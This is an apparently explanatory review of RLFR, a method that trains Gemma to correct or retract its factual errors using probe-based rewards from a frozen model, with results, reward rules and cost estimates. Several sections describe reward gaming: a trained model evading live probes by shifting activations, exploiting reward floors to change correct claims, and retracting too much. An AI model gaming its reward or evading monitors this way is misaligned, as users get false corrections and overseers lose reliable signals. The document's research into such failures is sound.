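Precision matters because the correction and retraction probes were trained only on responses to unsupported claims, with no examples of Gemma "correcting" a true one. In the evaluation, between 12 and 15 per cent of the flagged claims were not errors. When such a claim is flagged during training, the probe may therefore give a high score to a confident but harmful correction.

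### What the probes can learn from the grader

The grader's labels depend on the web, but the probe has only activations to go on and no way to look up a fact. It learns which internal states tend to accompany claims that fail the check, and the best it can do is estimate

p*(h) = P(the grader rejects the claim | activations h)

If two claims produce the same activations, they get the same score, even if one is true and the other false. For example, Gemma might guess the birthplaces of many obscure painters, with activations that show only that it is guessing. If 60 per cent of the guesses are false, a well-calibrated probe scores them all 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 flags none of them. If 80 per cent are false, it flags them all, including the 20 per cent that are correct. More labels would make these estimates more precise but would not separate the correct guesses from the false ones.

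The probe fails more completely when the model's activations contain no sign of an error. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive after Gemma's training data ended. Gemma names the previous one with the same activations as for any well-known fact. The grader finds the change on the web and labels the claim false, but the probe can't predict that label from the activations. Confident misconceptions cause the same problem, as the evidence on association-driven errors showed. Readers are also least likely to suspect these errors, since the model shows no uncertainty about them.

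The probe can also learn the grader's mistakes if they are consistent. Random mistakes mostly make its predictions less precise. Obeso and colleagues note that search engines sometimes fail to find evidence that exists. If the grader tends to reject real but obscure citations for this reason, the probe will learn to flag citations that are hard to find online.

Contested claims are another source of bias. One of the trained model's answers stated that men reject unfair offers more often than women in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. The grader labelled the claim false and accepted a correction saying that research does not show this, although its own notes describe findings that vary by study and context. A binary label cannot record that disagreement, and the evaluation would not reveal the problem because the same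 grader evaluates the final model.

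## How a probe score becomes a reward

Once the four probes are trained, reinforcement learning uses neither the grader nor web search. The frozen model supplies every reward, partly through the probes on its activations and partly through short written judgements about the form of each intervention. Prasad and colleagues start with three identical copies of Gemma: the trained model, the frozen model, and the reference model for the KL penalty. They replace the reference model with the current trained model every 192 steps, which happens once in a 360-step run, so the penalty measures divergence from the original Gemma only for the first 192 steps.

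### One training step

Each update of the weights uses 32,768 interventions, which come about as follows.

1. The trained model answers 32 prompts, 16 times each, giving 512 answers.
2. The frozen model processes these answers. The localization probe finds the claims, and the classification probe flags those that score at least 0.7.
3. The trained model writes 32 interventions on each of a random selection of flagged claims.
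4. The frozen model judges in writing whether each intervention is readable, which action it takes and whether it is specific.
5. The correction or retraction probe scores the interventions that pass, again from the frozen model's activations.
6. The training algorithm compares the rewards within each group of 32 and updates the trained model's weights.

*Drop the Act* (2026) also scores a trained model's text with a probe on a frozen model, to make written reasoning more faithful. Its probe estimates whether each reasoning step is performative, and the method averages these estimates to score the whole output. RLFR scores each intervention on a single claim separately, so the reward is tied to a specific fact.

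One update needs 1,024 flagged claims, but the procedure selects twice as many because some groups of interventions turn out to be useless for training. On the test prompts, the probes flag about 12 claims in each of the original Gemma's answers. At that rate, 512 answers would provide about 6,000 claims, which is more than enough.

The model writes its interventions in a separate context. It receives the question, the answer up to the flagged claim and the instructions described earlier, then writes brief reasoning, a label (maintain, correct or retract) and a response. During training, the response does not go back into the answer.

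The published descriptions differ on which model writes the interventions. It is the trained model in the paper's main text and in the shorter account by Prasad and colleagues, but the original Gemma in the appendix. The trained model is much more likely, because the method includes a penalty, described below, that adjusts until retractions make up 40 per cent of corrections and retractions combined. If the original Gemma wrote them all, that share would stay near the 21 per cent in the probes' training data, whatever the penalty.

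### Judging form in writing

The correction and retraction probes predict whether an intervention resolves an error. That prediction doesn't require detecting whether the intervention is well written, so the frozen model checks the writing by answering prompts about the text.

The first check is whether the intervention is legible and reads as the author reconsidering their own answer. Because the instructions present the answer as a student's work, the model may write that "the student made an error", and an intervention worded that way receives no reward.

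The frozen model then identifies the action from the text of the intervention, and the reward is 0 if the label and the text disagree. Corrections can earn more than retractions, so without this check the model being trained could gain by labelling a retraction as a correction.

The last check is for specificity. A correction must say what was wrong and give a concrete replacement. Suppose the flagged claim is that Bear Stearns collapsed in September 2008. The reply "Bear Stearns was sold to JPMorgan Chase in March 2008" is true, but it fails because the reader has to work out which part of the claim was wrong. A retraction must name what it withdraws, so it can express doubt about "the 40% figure" but not about "the details I just mentioned."

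These judgements do not depend on whether the intervention is true. In one example from the prompt, the original text correctly says that Marie Curie was born in 1867, and a "correction" to the 1850s passes because it is specific. Only the probes can prevent such a correction from earning a high reward.

Corrections also undergo a stricter test of whether the replacement is as specific as the original claim. Changing 1867 to "the 1800s" fails. The correction about Leslie Valiant's non-existent book would probably fail too, which would limit its reward, even though the grader counted the error as fixed.

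### The reward rules

The correction probe's score, c, and the retraction probe's score, s, are each an estimated probability of success. Clipping a number to a range means replacing it with the lower limit if it is below the range and with the upper limit if it is above.

| Intervention | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or refers to the student or grader | 0 |
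| Maintains the claim, or does not match its label | 0 |
| Correction as specific as the claim | c, clipped to 0.1–0.95 |
| Correction less specific than the claim | c, clipped to 0.1–0.65 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (s − λ), with s − λ first clipped to 0.1–0.95 |

The published rules cover outputs labelled as corrections or retractions. An output labelled "maintain" presumably also earns 0, since neither probe applies to it.

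Prasad and colleagues call 0.65 the retraction reward cap, but they multiply a retraction's reward by it, so a retraction earns between 0.065 and about 0.62 (0.65 × 0.95). For corrections that fail the stricter test, 0.65 does act as a cap.

Because of the lower limits, even a specific correction that the probe scores as almost certainly wrong earns 0.1, while maintaining the claim earns 0. This is reasonable when the flagged claim is false, but about a tenth of the claims flagged in the original Gemma's answers are not errors, and the model gets no reward for defending them. It learned to change a claim whenever it was flagged. In the evaluation, Gemma maintained about 37 per cent of the wrongly flagged claims before training, about 5 per cent after 60 steps, and none after 360.

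### Balancing corrections and retractions

The quantity λ (lambda) is a penalty on retractions, needed because retracting is much easier than correcting. With the uneven weights described earlier, a typical retraction scores about 0.53 and a typical correction about 0.26. The multiplier alone would lower the retraction's reward to 0.65 × 0.53, or about 0.34, which is still more than the correction earns. Without λ, a model could learn to retract almost everything, leaving the reader with few facts.

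Prasad and colleagues therefore set a target of 60 corrections to 40 retractions. They start λ at 0 and change it at every step:

λ ← λ + 0.2 (r − 0.4)

Here r is the observed share of retractions among the corrections and retractions that are legible and match their labels. If 70 per cent are retractions, λ rises by 0.06, and if 20 per cent are, it falls by 0.04. A penalty adjusted in this way until a constraint holds is called a Lagrange multiplier. With the typical scores in the example, corrections and retractions would earn the same reward once λ reached about 0.13. At λ's maximum of 1.0, every acceptable retraction earns the minimum reward of 0.065.

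Evaluations during training show that Gemma first learned to retract more errors and later to fix more of them. Of the errors that the probes had caught, it correctly retracted about 13 per cent and fixed 4 per cent at the start. After 60 steps it retracted 50 per cent and fixed only 3 per cent. By step 96, correct retractions had dropped to 21 per cent and fixes had risen to 10 per cent. The model probably found the easier reward from retractions first, and then λ rose and made corrections worth attempting. This is an inference, because Prasad and colleagues do not report the values of λ.

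### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that Bear Stearns collapsed in September 2008, the model writes four interventions on it instead of 32, and λ is 0.1. The probe scores are invented, and the example leaves out the KL penalty.

| Intervention | Probe score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: it did not collapse then, but was sold to JPMorgan Chase in March 2008 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.536 |
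| Retraction: the September 2008 date may be wrong | 0.80 | 0.65 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.455 | +0.191 |
| Maintain: the claim is correct | none | 0 | −0.264 |
| Illegible reply | none | −0.20 | −0.464 |

The four rewards have a mean of about 0.264, and each advantage is the reward minus this mean. Training makes the correction much more likely, the retraction somewhat more likely, and the other two less likely. If the correction had failed the stricter test, its reward would have been 0.65, still higher than the retraction's.

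A less certain correction can receive a lower reward than a retraction. In this example, the two rewards are equal when the correction scores 0.455. Training therefore encourages the model to correct a claim when the probe scores the replacement fairly highly, and to retract it otherwise.

This break-even point favours risky corrections more than the scores suggest, because of the same uneven weights. If the probes fitted the weighted data exactly, a correction score of 0.455 would mean about a 29 per cent chance of success, and a retraction score of 0.80 about an 89 per cent chance. Both would earn the same reward, although the correction would probably fail and could leave the reader with a new false claim.

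### From rewards to new weights

A group is useful only if its rewards differ. If Gemma can't produce the right answer, all 32 interventions may be corrections with scores below 0.1. Clipping raises each score to 0.1, so every advantage is 0 and the procedure drops the group. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe reward to train a model that generates tasks, warns of the same problem. A probe may classify held-out examples well but provide almost no training signal, because it gives nearly the same score to everything the current model produces.

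The procedure then divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch. Many methods divide by the standard deviation within each group, which can exaggerate small differences. For example, if one pair of interventions has rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 and another has 0.10 and 0.90, scaling within each pair would turn both sets of advantages into +1 and −1. Scaling across the batch keeps the second pair's advantages 40 times as large as the first's, so a trivial difference in probe scores has little effect on the weights.

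The update itself follows CISPO, an algorithm for this kind of training. In simplified form, the change to the weights is proportional to

Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ_it, 4) · A_i · ∇_θ log π_θ(y_it | earlier text)

where y_it is token t of intervention i, A_i is the intervention's advantage, and θ stands for the trained model's weights. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction in which changing the weights makes the token more likely. The factor ρ_it corrects for a delay. The model writes enough text for four updates at once, so by the second update its weights differ from those that produced the text. ρ_it is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the limit of 4 keeps a few tokens from dominating the update. The KL penalty enters as a deduction from the reward.

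### The reward falls on interventions

The reward depends on how the model responds to the claims in its answer that the probes flag, not on how accurate the answer was. An answer with few errors is slightly less useful for training because it gives the model fewer claims to respond to.

The paper does not state outright which tokens the updates apply to, but its figures are consistent with updating only the intervention tokens. A training sequence averages about 3,500 tokens, including both trainable and non-trainable ones, and an intervention averages about 180, or 5 per cent. The rest would be the instructions, the question and the answer, which serve as context.

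All 32 interventions in a group follow the same answer, and their advantages add up to 0. If the updates included the answer's tokens, each token would have the same gradient in all 32 cases, so its contributions would cancel out when multiplied by the advantages. Comparing interventions on one claim therefore cannot show whether the model should have made that claim.

The 10 per cent fall in errors in the model's ordinary answers (the policy reduction) is therefore a side effect, presumably because the same weights produce both the answers and the interventions.

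### What freezing the model changes

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give an equation that shows why it matters whose activations the probe reads. They write it for a penalty on an unwanted concept, added up over tokens. For a reward with one score per text, it takes a simpler form. Let z be the probe's score for text y, and r(z) the reward. The expected reward J is the sum over all possible texts of each text's probability times its reward:

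J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(z)

Changing the weights can affect both factors, so the gradient has two terms:

∇_θ J = E[ r(z) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ] + E[ r′(z) · ∇_θ z ]

Here r′ is the slope of the reward function. The term with log π_θ changes which texts the model produces. The term with ∇_θ z changes a given text's score by changing the activations behind it, without changing the words.

Suppose the model can write only two interventions, a good one that scores 0.8 and a bad one that scores 0.2. It writes the good one with probability 0.3 and the bad one with probability 0.7, so the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If the model learns to write the good one 60 per cent of the time, the expected reward rises to 0.56 and readers benefit. If instead the activations shift so that the bad one also scores 0.8, the expected reward rises to 0.80, but readers see the same text as before.

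Freezing rules out that second route. The score z then depends only on the text and the original weights, which training does not change, so ∇_θ z is 0 and only the term with log π_θ remains. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gives the same reason for reading a frozen model, which is that the reward then depends on the generated text instead of the trained model's changing activations. In RLFR, the reward for a given text can still change because λ changes during training and the frozen model's written judgements involve some random sampling, but neither depends on the trained model's activations.

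### Frozen and live probes

A live probe reads the activations of the model being trained. Training can either block gradients at the live probe's score or let them pass through it. These two options, along with using a probe on a frozen model, give three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Activations come from | Terms in the gradient | Score of a fixed text during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | A frozen copy | Choice of text only | Stays the same |
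| Live probe, gradients blocked | The trained model | Choice of text only | Can drift as the weights change |
| Live probe, gradients passing | The trained model | Choice of text and activations | Changes, and training pushes it directly towards higher reward |

"Frozen" and "live" here describe the model that the probe reads. The probe has its own weights, which stay fixed in RLFR but which some other methods keep updating during training.

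Blocking gradients and freezing leave the same single term in the equation for one update, but their effects differ over many updates. As Fel and colleagues point out, a live probe's readings still change from one update to the next, because each update changes the activations. A bad correction that scored 0.3 early in training might score 0.6 later with the same wording. The model can therefore come to evade a live probe even when no gradient directly pushes it to do so.

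As training proceeds, a frozen copy's activations may stop representing those of the trained model. This matters in *EDIT* (2026), which trains a language model to grade work according to set rules. At each step of the grading, it reads the probability that a frozen copy assigns to each possible mark, and penalises departures from the correct mark. The copy is frozen so that training cannot reduce the penalty by shifting the readout without improving the grading. The penalty is meant to shape the trained model's own estimate of the mark, so the method works only if the copy still reflects that estimate. On 200 test outputs, the two models' estimates remained close, with a mean KL divergence of 0.026.

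RLFR's reward does not need this agreement. RLFR uses the frozen model to score text, and the score is useful if it ranks good interventions above bad ones, whatever the trained model's activations look like. Agreement starts to matter after training, when the probes run on the trained model's own activations.

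## How much factual accuracy improved

Prasad and colleagues tested RLFR on 999 held-out prompts, with three random seeds for each configuration. The original Gemma made about 17.5 factual errors per answer. The full RLFR system reduced this to about 7.4, a drop of 58 per cent, with individual seeds ranging from 56.6 to 59.3 per cent. The original Gemma also has three seeds, so the seeds probably control the random sampling of answers. If so, the narrow range doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

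The test covers only four of the dataset's eight domains, with about 250 prompts each on biographies, medicine, citations and law. It has none on science, history or geography. The prompts are the same kind as those used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles other kinds of factual questions.

### How the full system writes an answer

Reaching the 58 per cent figure requires running the probes while the model writes. The trained model drafts an answer, and the probes scan it from the start until they flag a claim. The model then intervenes on that claim using best-of-32 sampling. It writes 32 candidate interventions, the most common action among them is selected, and the correction or retraction probe picks the highest-scoring candidate with that action.

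If the winner is a correction or retraction, the system inserts it after the claim, the model continues from there, and the probes scan the new text. The process ends when the probes flag nothing more, after 30 interventions, or at the length limit. For comparison, Prasad and colleagues ran a version that records the interventions separately and leaves the answer unchanged.

### Where the 58 per cent comes from

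The total has three parts. Let G₀ be the number of errors in the original model's answer, G₁ the number in the trained model's ordinary answer, and G₂ the number when the model continues after inline interventions. Let C be the number of those errors that the probes catch, s the share of caught errors that the interventions resolve, and W the number of correct claims that the interventions wrongly change. Then

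total reduction = (G₀ − G₁)/G₀ + (G₁ − G₂)/G₀ + (C·s − W)/G₀

For one seed, the published counts give the following.

| Source of the reduction | Calculation | Share of original errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in ordinary answers (policy reduction) | (17.46 − 15.65) / 17.46 | 10.4% |
| Fewer errors once interventions are in the text | (15.65 − 9.44) / 17.46 | 35.6% |
| Errors resolved, minus correct claims changed | (5.23 × 0.59 − 0.97) / 17.46 | 12.1% |
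| Total, before rounding the parts | | 58.0% |

The 0.59 in the third row is the sum of the 21.3 per cent of caught errors that the model fixed and the 37.7 per cent that it correctly retracted. Over the three seeds, the parts average about 10, 35 and 13 per cent.

In this seed, the final answers contain about 7.3 errors each. The probes missed 4.2 of them, the interventions failed to resolve 2.1, and the model introduced the other 1.0 by changing correct claims. Better probes would therefore help more than better interventions, at least at this threshold.

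Inline interventions reduce errors mostly by changing the rest of the answer. The model may become more cautious, or later claims may have fewer early errors to build on. Inline answers also contain fewer claims, 59.1 on average compared with 63.6 for the original model, but this explains little of the reduction. In the seed above, the number of errors fell by 46 per cent before counting any that the interventions resolved, and the share of claims that were false fell by 41 per cent, from 27.7 to 16.2 per cent.

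Another possible explanation is that the grader misses errors in inline answers. It reads the interventions along with the answer, so it might overlook a false claim that an intervention retracts. The probes provide a partial check because they don't rely on the grader. They flagged about 11 claims per answer when the interventions were separate and about 6 when they were inline. That fall is close to the 40 per cent drop in errors that the grader found, so most of the effect is probably real.

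### What the training added

Much of the 58 per cent could be achieved without reinforcement learning, by attaching the probes to the original Gemma and inserting that model's own interventions. The table compares this option with RLFR and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example outputs. The figures for the original Gemma and RLFR are averages over three seeds, calculated from the published counts, with one intervention drawn for each flagged claim.

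| Model | Ordinary answer | Interventions kept separate | Inline interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0% | 6% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned on the probe data (one seed) | about −1% | 10% | 39% |
| Trained with RLFR | 10% | 31% | 57% |

Best-of-32 sampling, which generates 32 candidates per claim, adds only about one point to RLFR's 57 per cent. It mainly changes the mix of interventions. The model fixes 22 per cent of caught errors, up from 18, and correctly retracts 36 per cent, down from 38.

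The measured effect of training depends on the comparison. Training alone removes 10 per cent of the errors. When the probes and inline interventions are already in place, it increases the reduction by 26 points, from 31 to 57 per cent. The middle column gives the clearest evidence that the model learned to write better interventions, because the interventions there cannot affect the rest of the answer. Training increases the reduction in that column from 6 to 31 per cent, and only 10 of those 25 points come from better ordinary answers.

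The fine-tuning comparison tests whether the labelled examples would be enough without a reward. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma on the correction and retraction data in two passes, for a total of 2,756 updates of 128 examples each. This implies a dataset of about 176,000 examples, almost exactly the number of corrections and retractions that the grader had marked as successful, so the model seems to have learned by imitating only those. One of the two learning rates they tried often produced gibberish, so they evaluated the other.

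The fine-tuned model did better than the original with interventions, but its ordinary answers did not improve. The paper reports a policy reduction of −0.01 per cent for this model, but the other published parts add up to the stated totals only if the figure is about −1.3 per cent, which would mean slightly more errors than before. The model also relied more on retraction, correctly retracting about three times as many errors as it fixed, compared with about 1.6 times as many for RLFR with best-of-32 sampling.

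This supports reinforcement learning over simple imitation, but the two methods did not receive equal amounts of feedback. RLFR used scores for nearly 12 million interventions, while fine-tuning made two passes over 176,000. Prasad and colleagues judged a much larger labelled dataset too expensive, but they could have used the probes to build one cheaply, by picking the best of many new interventions for Gemma to imitate. Because they did not test this, it is unclear how much of RLFR's advantage comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the larger volume of feedback that the probes make practical.

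### How the gains developed during training

Prasad and colleagues also evaluated the model at intermediate steps. In these evaluations, they kept interventions separate and drew one for each flagged claim. The figures below are averages over the three seeds.

| Training step | Errors per ordinary answer | Caught errors fixed | Caught errors correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 4% | 13% |
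| 60 | 17.5 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 17.3 | 10% | 21% |
| 180 | 16.4 | 12% | 32% |
| 264 | 15.9 | 15% | 39% |
| 360 | 15.8 | 17% | 36% |

After 60 training steps, the model correctly retracted half of the caught errors, but its ordinary answers were no more accurate, so learning to retract was not enough to improve them. Most of the improvement came between steps 96 and 264, while the model was also learning to fix more errors. The model could have improved by learning new facts or by making better use of facts it already knew.

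Longer training would probably not have reduced errors in ordinary answers much further under this setup. These errors averaged about 15.5 at step 300, slightly fewer than at step 360. The share of errors that the model fixed was still rising when training ended, so more training might have improved the interventions.

### Retractions count as much as corrections

The evaluation gives a correct retraction the same credit as a correction. By that measure, the model's interventions resolved 53 per cent of caught errors at step 60 and 52 per cent at step 360, the end of training. But at step 60 the model almost never supplied the right fact. The training reward favoured corrections because they supply the right fact, so the headline measure misses part of what the training was meant to achieve.

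Counting only corrections gives a stricter result. In the seed broken down above, the model fixed about 1.1 errors per answer and correctly retracted 2.0, but it also changed 1.0 correct claims. Subtracting those changes from the fixes leaves a net gain of only about 0.1 per answer and lowers the total reduction from 58 to 47 per cent. This stricter count is more accurate for a reader who needs the right date or citation, but too harsh for one who mainly needs to know which statements to distrust, since a retraction gives that warning.

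Even when the model corrects an error, it often doesn't supply the right fact. Prasad and colleagues publish 20 randomly chosen interventions, seven of which the grader marked as fixed. In five of the seven, the model withdraws something it invented and replaces it with a general statement, as in the Valiant example earlier. In another, the model had named a perfumer, Mauricio Kremer, at the Brazilian company Natura. It then corrected itself, saying that no such perfumer is known there and that Natura develops fragrances with in-house teams and outside partners. An invented person has no correct replacement, so this may be the best available answer, but the reader learns little from it. Twenty examples are too few to estimate how common such corrections are.

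A failed correction can also add an error. The model credited the comedian Marc Maron with a memoir that does not exist, then tried to correct this by saying he had never published a book, although he has published several. When interventions are kept separate, the evaluation counts such a case as one remaining error, even though the reader has seen two false statements.

### Correct claims that the model changes

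The evaluation counts damage to correct claims, which occurs roughly once per answer and takes about 5 points off the total reduction. In one example, while explaining when a court will order someone to carry out a contract, the model made up a sculptor called Moreau who refuses to finish a statue. The probes flagged the sentence, and the model then added a correction saying that no known sculptor of that name had made such a statue, which made a harmless illustration confusing.

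Maintaining a claim earned no reward, so the trained model maintains almost none of the claims that the probes wrongly flag. Best-of-32 sampling has a similar effect on the original Gemma without training. The share of these claims that Gemma maintains falls from about 37 per cent to about 3 per cent, because "maintain" is rarely the most common choice among 32 candidates.

Users can't take a correction as evidence that the model reconsidered the claim and found it wrong. The classification probe and its threshold provide almost all of the protection against false alarms.

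### One grader for training and evaluation

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final answers with much the same prompts that it had used to label the probes' training data. A mistake that Gemini makes in both labeling and grading can therefore count as an improvement in accuracy, as with the claim about the ultimatum game. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are "internally consistent by construction".

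As a safeguard, the researchers manually audited both the claim labels and the intervention grades, as mentioned earlier. They repeated the web searches, checked that the grader had marked out a sensible claim, and judged whether the claim's label fitted the context. The sample included ambiguous names, hard-to-verify claims, and answers with many citations.

The audit makes gross failures of the grader unlikely, but without a published rate of agreement, it is unclear whether the grader's remaining mistakes are small compared with the gains. The 10 per cent policy reduction amounts to fewer than two errors in an answer with more than 60 claims, so even a slight grader bias towards the trained model's phrasing could account for some of it. Such a bias would matter less to the 58 per cent reduction, which amounts to about ten errors per answer. A second grader from another developer, or human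 fact-checkers who did not know which model wrote each answer, would test both figures better.

### Inline interventions can derail an answer

The answers never contained interventions during reinforcement learning, so the trained model had no practice writing after them. Early versions of the system sometimes got stuck in a loop, with the probes flagging the text right after each intervention. Adding line breaks after the interventions stopped this.

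In about 3 per cent of inline answers, the model still alternates between making claims and retracting them. This usually starts with a wrong intervention near the beginning that contradicts the premise of the question. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court decision, the model first corrected a false detail about a raid on a logging operation. Later it wrongly wrote that it was not familiar with the case, and from then on it alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written.

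Prasad and colleagues expect a more capable model, or training with inline interventions, to solve the problem, but they have not tested either. The number of errors per answer doesn't measure how useless such an answer is to the person who asked.

### Side effects on ordinary answers

The trained model made about as many checkable claims as the original, averaging 63.4 per ordinary answer compared with 63.6, so it did not reduce errors by stating less. However, the grader can leave a claim undecided, and the published counts don't show how much of the drop in errors came from more supported claims and how much from more undecided ones. A shift towards statements that are hard to check could therefore produce the same figures.

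Training changed the model's word choices somewhat more in false claims than in supported ones. Prasad and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original Gemma and the trained model at each token. It averaged 0.0166 on false claims and 0.0127 on supported ones in the original model's answers, and 0.0187 and 0.0151 in the trained model's answers. Because the variation between answers was large, these results only suggest that training affected false claims more, and they don't show that it left supported ones unchanged.

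Scores on ten standard benchmarks mostly stayed within a point of the original model's.

| Benchmark | Subject | Original Gemma | After RLFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and professional knowledge | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 55.4 | 55.2 |
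| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 83.8 | 83.6 |

The exception is MMLU, where the score fell by 2 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if the test used all of them, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It is a concern for a method meant to improve factual accuracy, because MMLU tests factual knowledge more directly than most of the other benchmarks. But the scoring software extracted each answer from the model's free text by matching patterns, so a change in how the model phrases its answers could lower the score without any loss of knowledge.

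The mathematics results offer limited reassurance, because the test scored the model far below its reported ability and so may have missed a decline. It gave the Gemma model 23.3 on MATH, while Google reports 83.8 for the same model, and the gap on BBH is about 30 points. Prasad and colleagues suggest differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring as possible causes.

The researchers also had Gemini compare 999 pairs of answers without telling it which model wrote which. They asked it to consider accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and let it search the web. It preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9 per cent of pairs, which is indistinguishable from an even split. This is good evidence against a general loss of quality, but it suggests that a 10 per cent reduction in errors is too small to affect an overall judgement. The comparison used only ordinary answers.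 Nobody has published a similar test of answers with inline interventions, which produce the 58 per cent reduction in errors but interrupt the text about six times per answer.

### Later versions and related experiments

Prasad and colleagues later added the full fine-tuning comparison to the paper after readers asked for it. An earlier version described only a smaller attempt, in which fine-tuning on corrections alone raised the share of errors fixed by about 2 to 4 percentage points. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of RLFR or a test of it on any model other than Gemma-3-12B-IT, and the existing results cover only one family of prompts.

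Related experiments give mixed evidence on whether internal signals make good rewards. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses them to train several cooperating models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Part of the reward comes from a small scoring network whose weights stay fixed during training. The network's inputs include the strength of signals from a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The paper reports that such signals can be effective as part of the reward, but the training aims to keep answers faithful to the documents, which is a different task from recalling facts.

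*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a negative result from robotics. Its experiments used units from a sparse autoencoder to score possible movements of a simulated robot. The units were related to the task and, in a small pilot, to whether the robot succeeded. Movements chosen by this score scored far higher than random ones, but the robot did not succeed more often. The experiments involved no training, and a robot controller differs greatly from a language model, so the result is not direct evidence against RLFR. It does mean that RLFR's gains have to be judged by the errors left in the trained model's answers, not by probe scores alone.

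## What a probe reward offers over checking the text

A probe on a frozen model also checks the text, because the frozen model receives only the prompt and the words that the trained model wrote. A judge that writes a grade processes the whole text and then generates the grade token by token, while a probe computes a score directly from activations partway through the same processing. This could take less compute, and it could preserve distinctions that the written grade loses. But neither a probe nor a judge without search has any evidence from outside the model, which is the main thing that search-backed checking provides.

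### What the rewards cost

The RLFR paper estimates that using the grader as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost

32,768 interventions × 300 steps × $0.035 = $344,064

where $0.035 is the price of one web-search request. Computing the actual rewards took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818. That is about 0.04 cents per intervention instead of 3.5 cents, a ratio of 90. It is also fast, at about two and a half minutes per step.

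The estimate for the grader leaves out the charge for the model itself, the waiting time, and the extra interventions that the procedure scores and then drops, all of which would raise it. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a more accurate reward would need fewer steps.

A larger problem is that the estimate assumes a separate search for every intervention, although the 32 interventions in each group respond to the same claim. One search per claim would cost 1,024 × 300 × $0.035, or $10,752, less than three times the cost of the probes. It would cost more in practice, because a model must still read the evidence for each intervention and some corrections introduce new facts that need their own search. Even so, most of the ninetyfold saving comes from comparing the probes with an expensive way of using search. Chen, Asai and colleagues already avoid much of this cost by fetching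 web pages once per prompt.

In Goodfire's web account of the work, Prasad and colleagues put the cost of about 360 steps at roughly $2,500 and estimate that the same budget would pay for only 3 to 5 steps with Gemini. At the paper's rates, however, rewards for 360 steps would cost about $4,600, and $2,500 would buy only about two steps with Gemini. The estimate of 3 to 5 steps fits a budget of $4,600 better than one of $2,500. Neither account explains the difference. A lower rate for the processors might explain it, but the web figure appears to cover the whole training run, which should cost more than the rewards alone.

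Both figures also omit the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Neither account gives that cost, but the grader made roughly a million search requests to check claims and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At $0.035 each, the labels would have cost about $58,000. The saving therefore depends on how many training runs share them.

| Runs of 300 steps | Grader as reward | Probes, including labels | Ratio |
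|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $344,000 | $62,000 | 6 |
| 5 | $1,720,000 | $77,000 | 22 |
| 20 | $6,881,000 | $134,000 | 51 |

Developers usually need many runs to settle on a reward and its parameters, so the later rows are realistic for a project that keeps the same model. A new model would need new probes, since its activations differ. The labels might still be useful, because Obeso and colleagues found that probes can detect errors in text that another model wrote. For a single run, though, searching once per claim could be cheaper than labelling a dataset and training probes on it.

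After training, a system can also use probes to flag doubtful claims as the model writes, without pausing for a search, because the probes read activations that the model computes anyway.

### Probe scores and written grades

A reward that takes little compute is useful only if it separates good interventions from bad ones. The most direct test is the comparison mentioned earlier, which used either the reward probes or Gemma's own written grades, on a scale of 1 to 10, to select among the original Gemma's interventions. As in the full system, the selection was limited to candidates with the most common action. The table shows the share of caught errors that the selected intervention fixed or correctly retracted, averaged over three seeds.

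| Candidates per error | Selected by probe | Selected by written grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 18.4% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| 32 | 30.7% | 21.8% |
| 256 | 34.5% | 21.8% |

The paper's text gives the gap at 256 candidates as nearly 15 percentage points, but it is about 13 in the published results. The difference is greatest for corrections. Selecting by probe raised the share of errors fixed from 4.2 to 14.0 per cent, while selecting by written grade raised it only to 5.8 per cent. The rate of correct retractions rose from 12.9 per cent to 20.4 per cent with the probe and 16.0 per cent with written grades. Written grades therefore help somewhat in picking good retractions, but barely help in picking correct replacement facts.

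The paper concludes that Gemma's activations contain a strong ordering of the interventions that Gemma cannot express in words. The results are consistent with this, but the probes' training may explain some of the gap between the probes and Gemma's written grades. The comparison would be fairer if Gemma had first been trained on the same labels to write its grades.

The scale of the grades matters as well. If Gemma gives whole numbers, 256 candidates share ten possible grades, so many tie for the highest and the choice between them is arbitrary. That could explain why the written grades hardly improve after eight candidates. A finer score is available from the model's output without any probe, by averaging the grades according to the probability that the model gives each one:

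expected grade = Σ g · P(g | text), for g from 1 to 10

Suppose Gemma gives two corrections the same written grade, 8. For the first, it gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, so the expected grade is 8.4. For the second, the remaining 0.4 is on 7, so the expected grade is 7.6. Expected grades can therefore distinguish corrections that receive the same written grade. They are worth testing as an alternative to the probe because Haller and colleagues found that comparing output probabilities can match a probe on simple true and false sentences.

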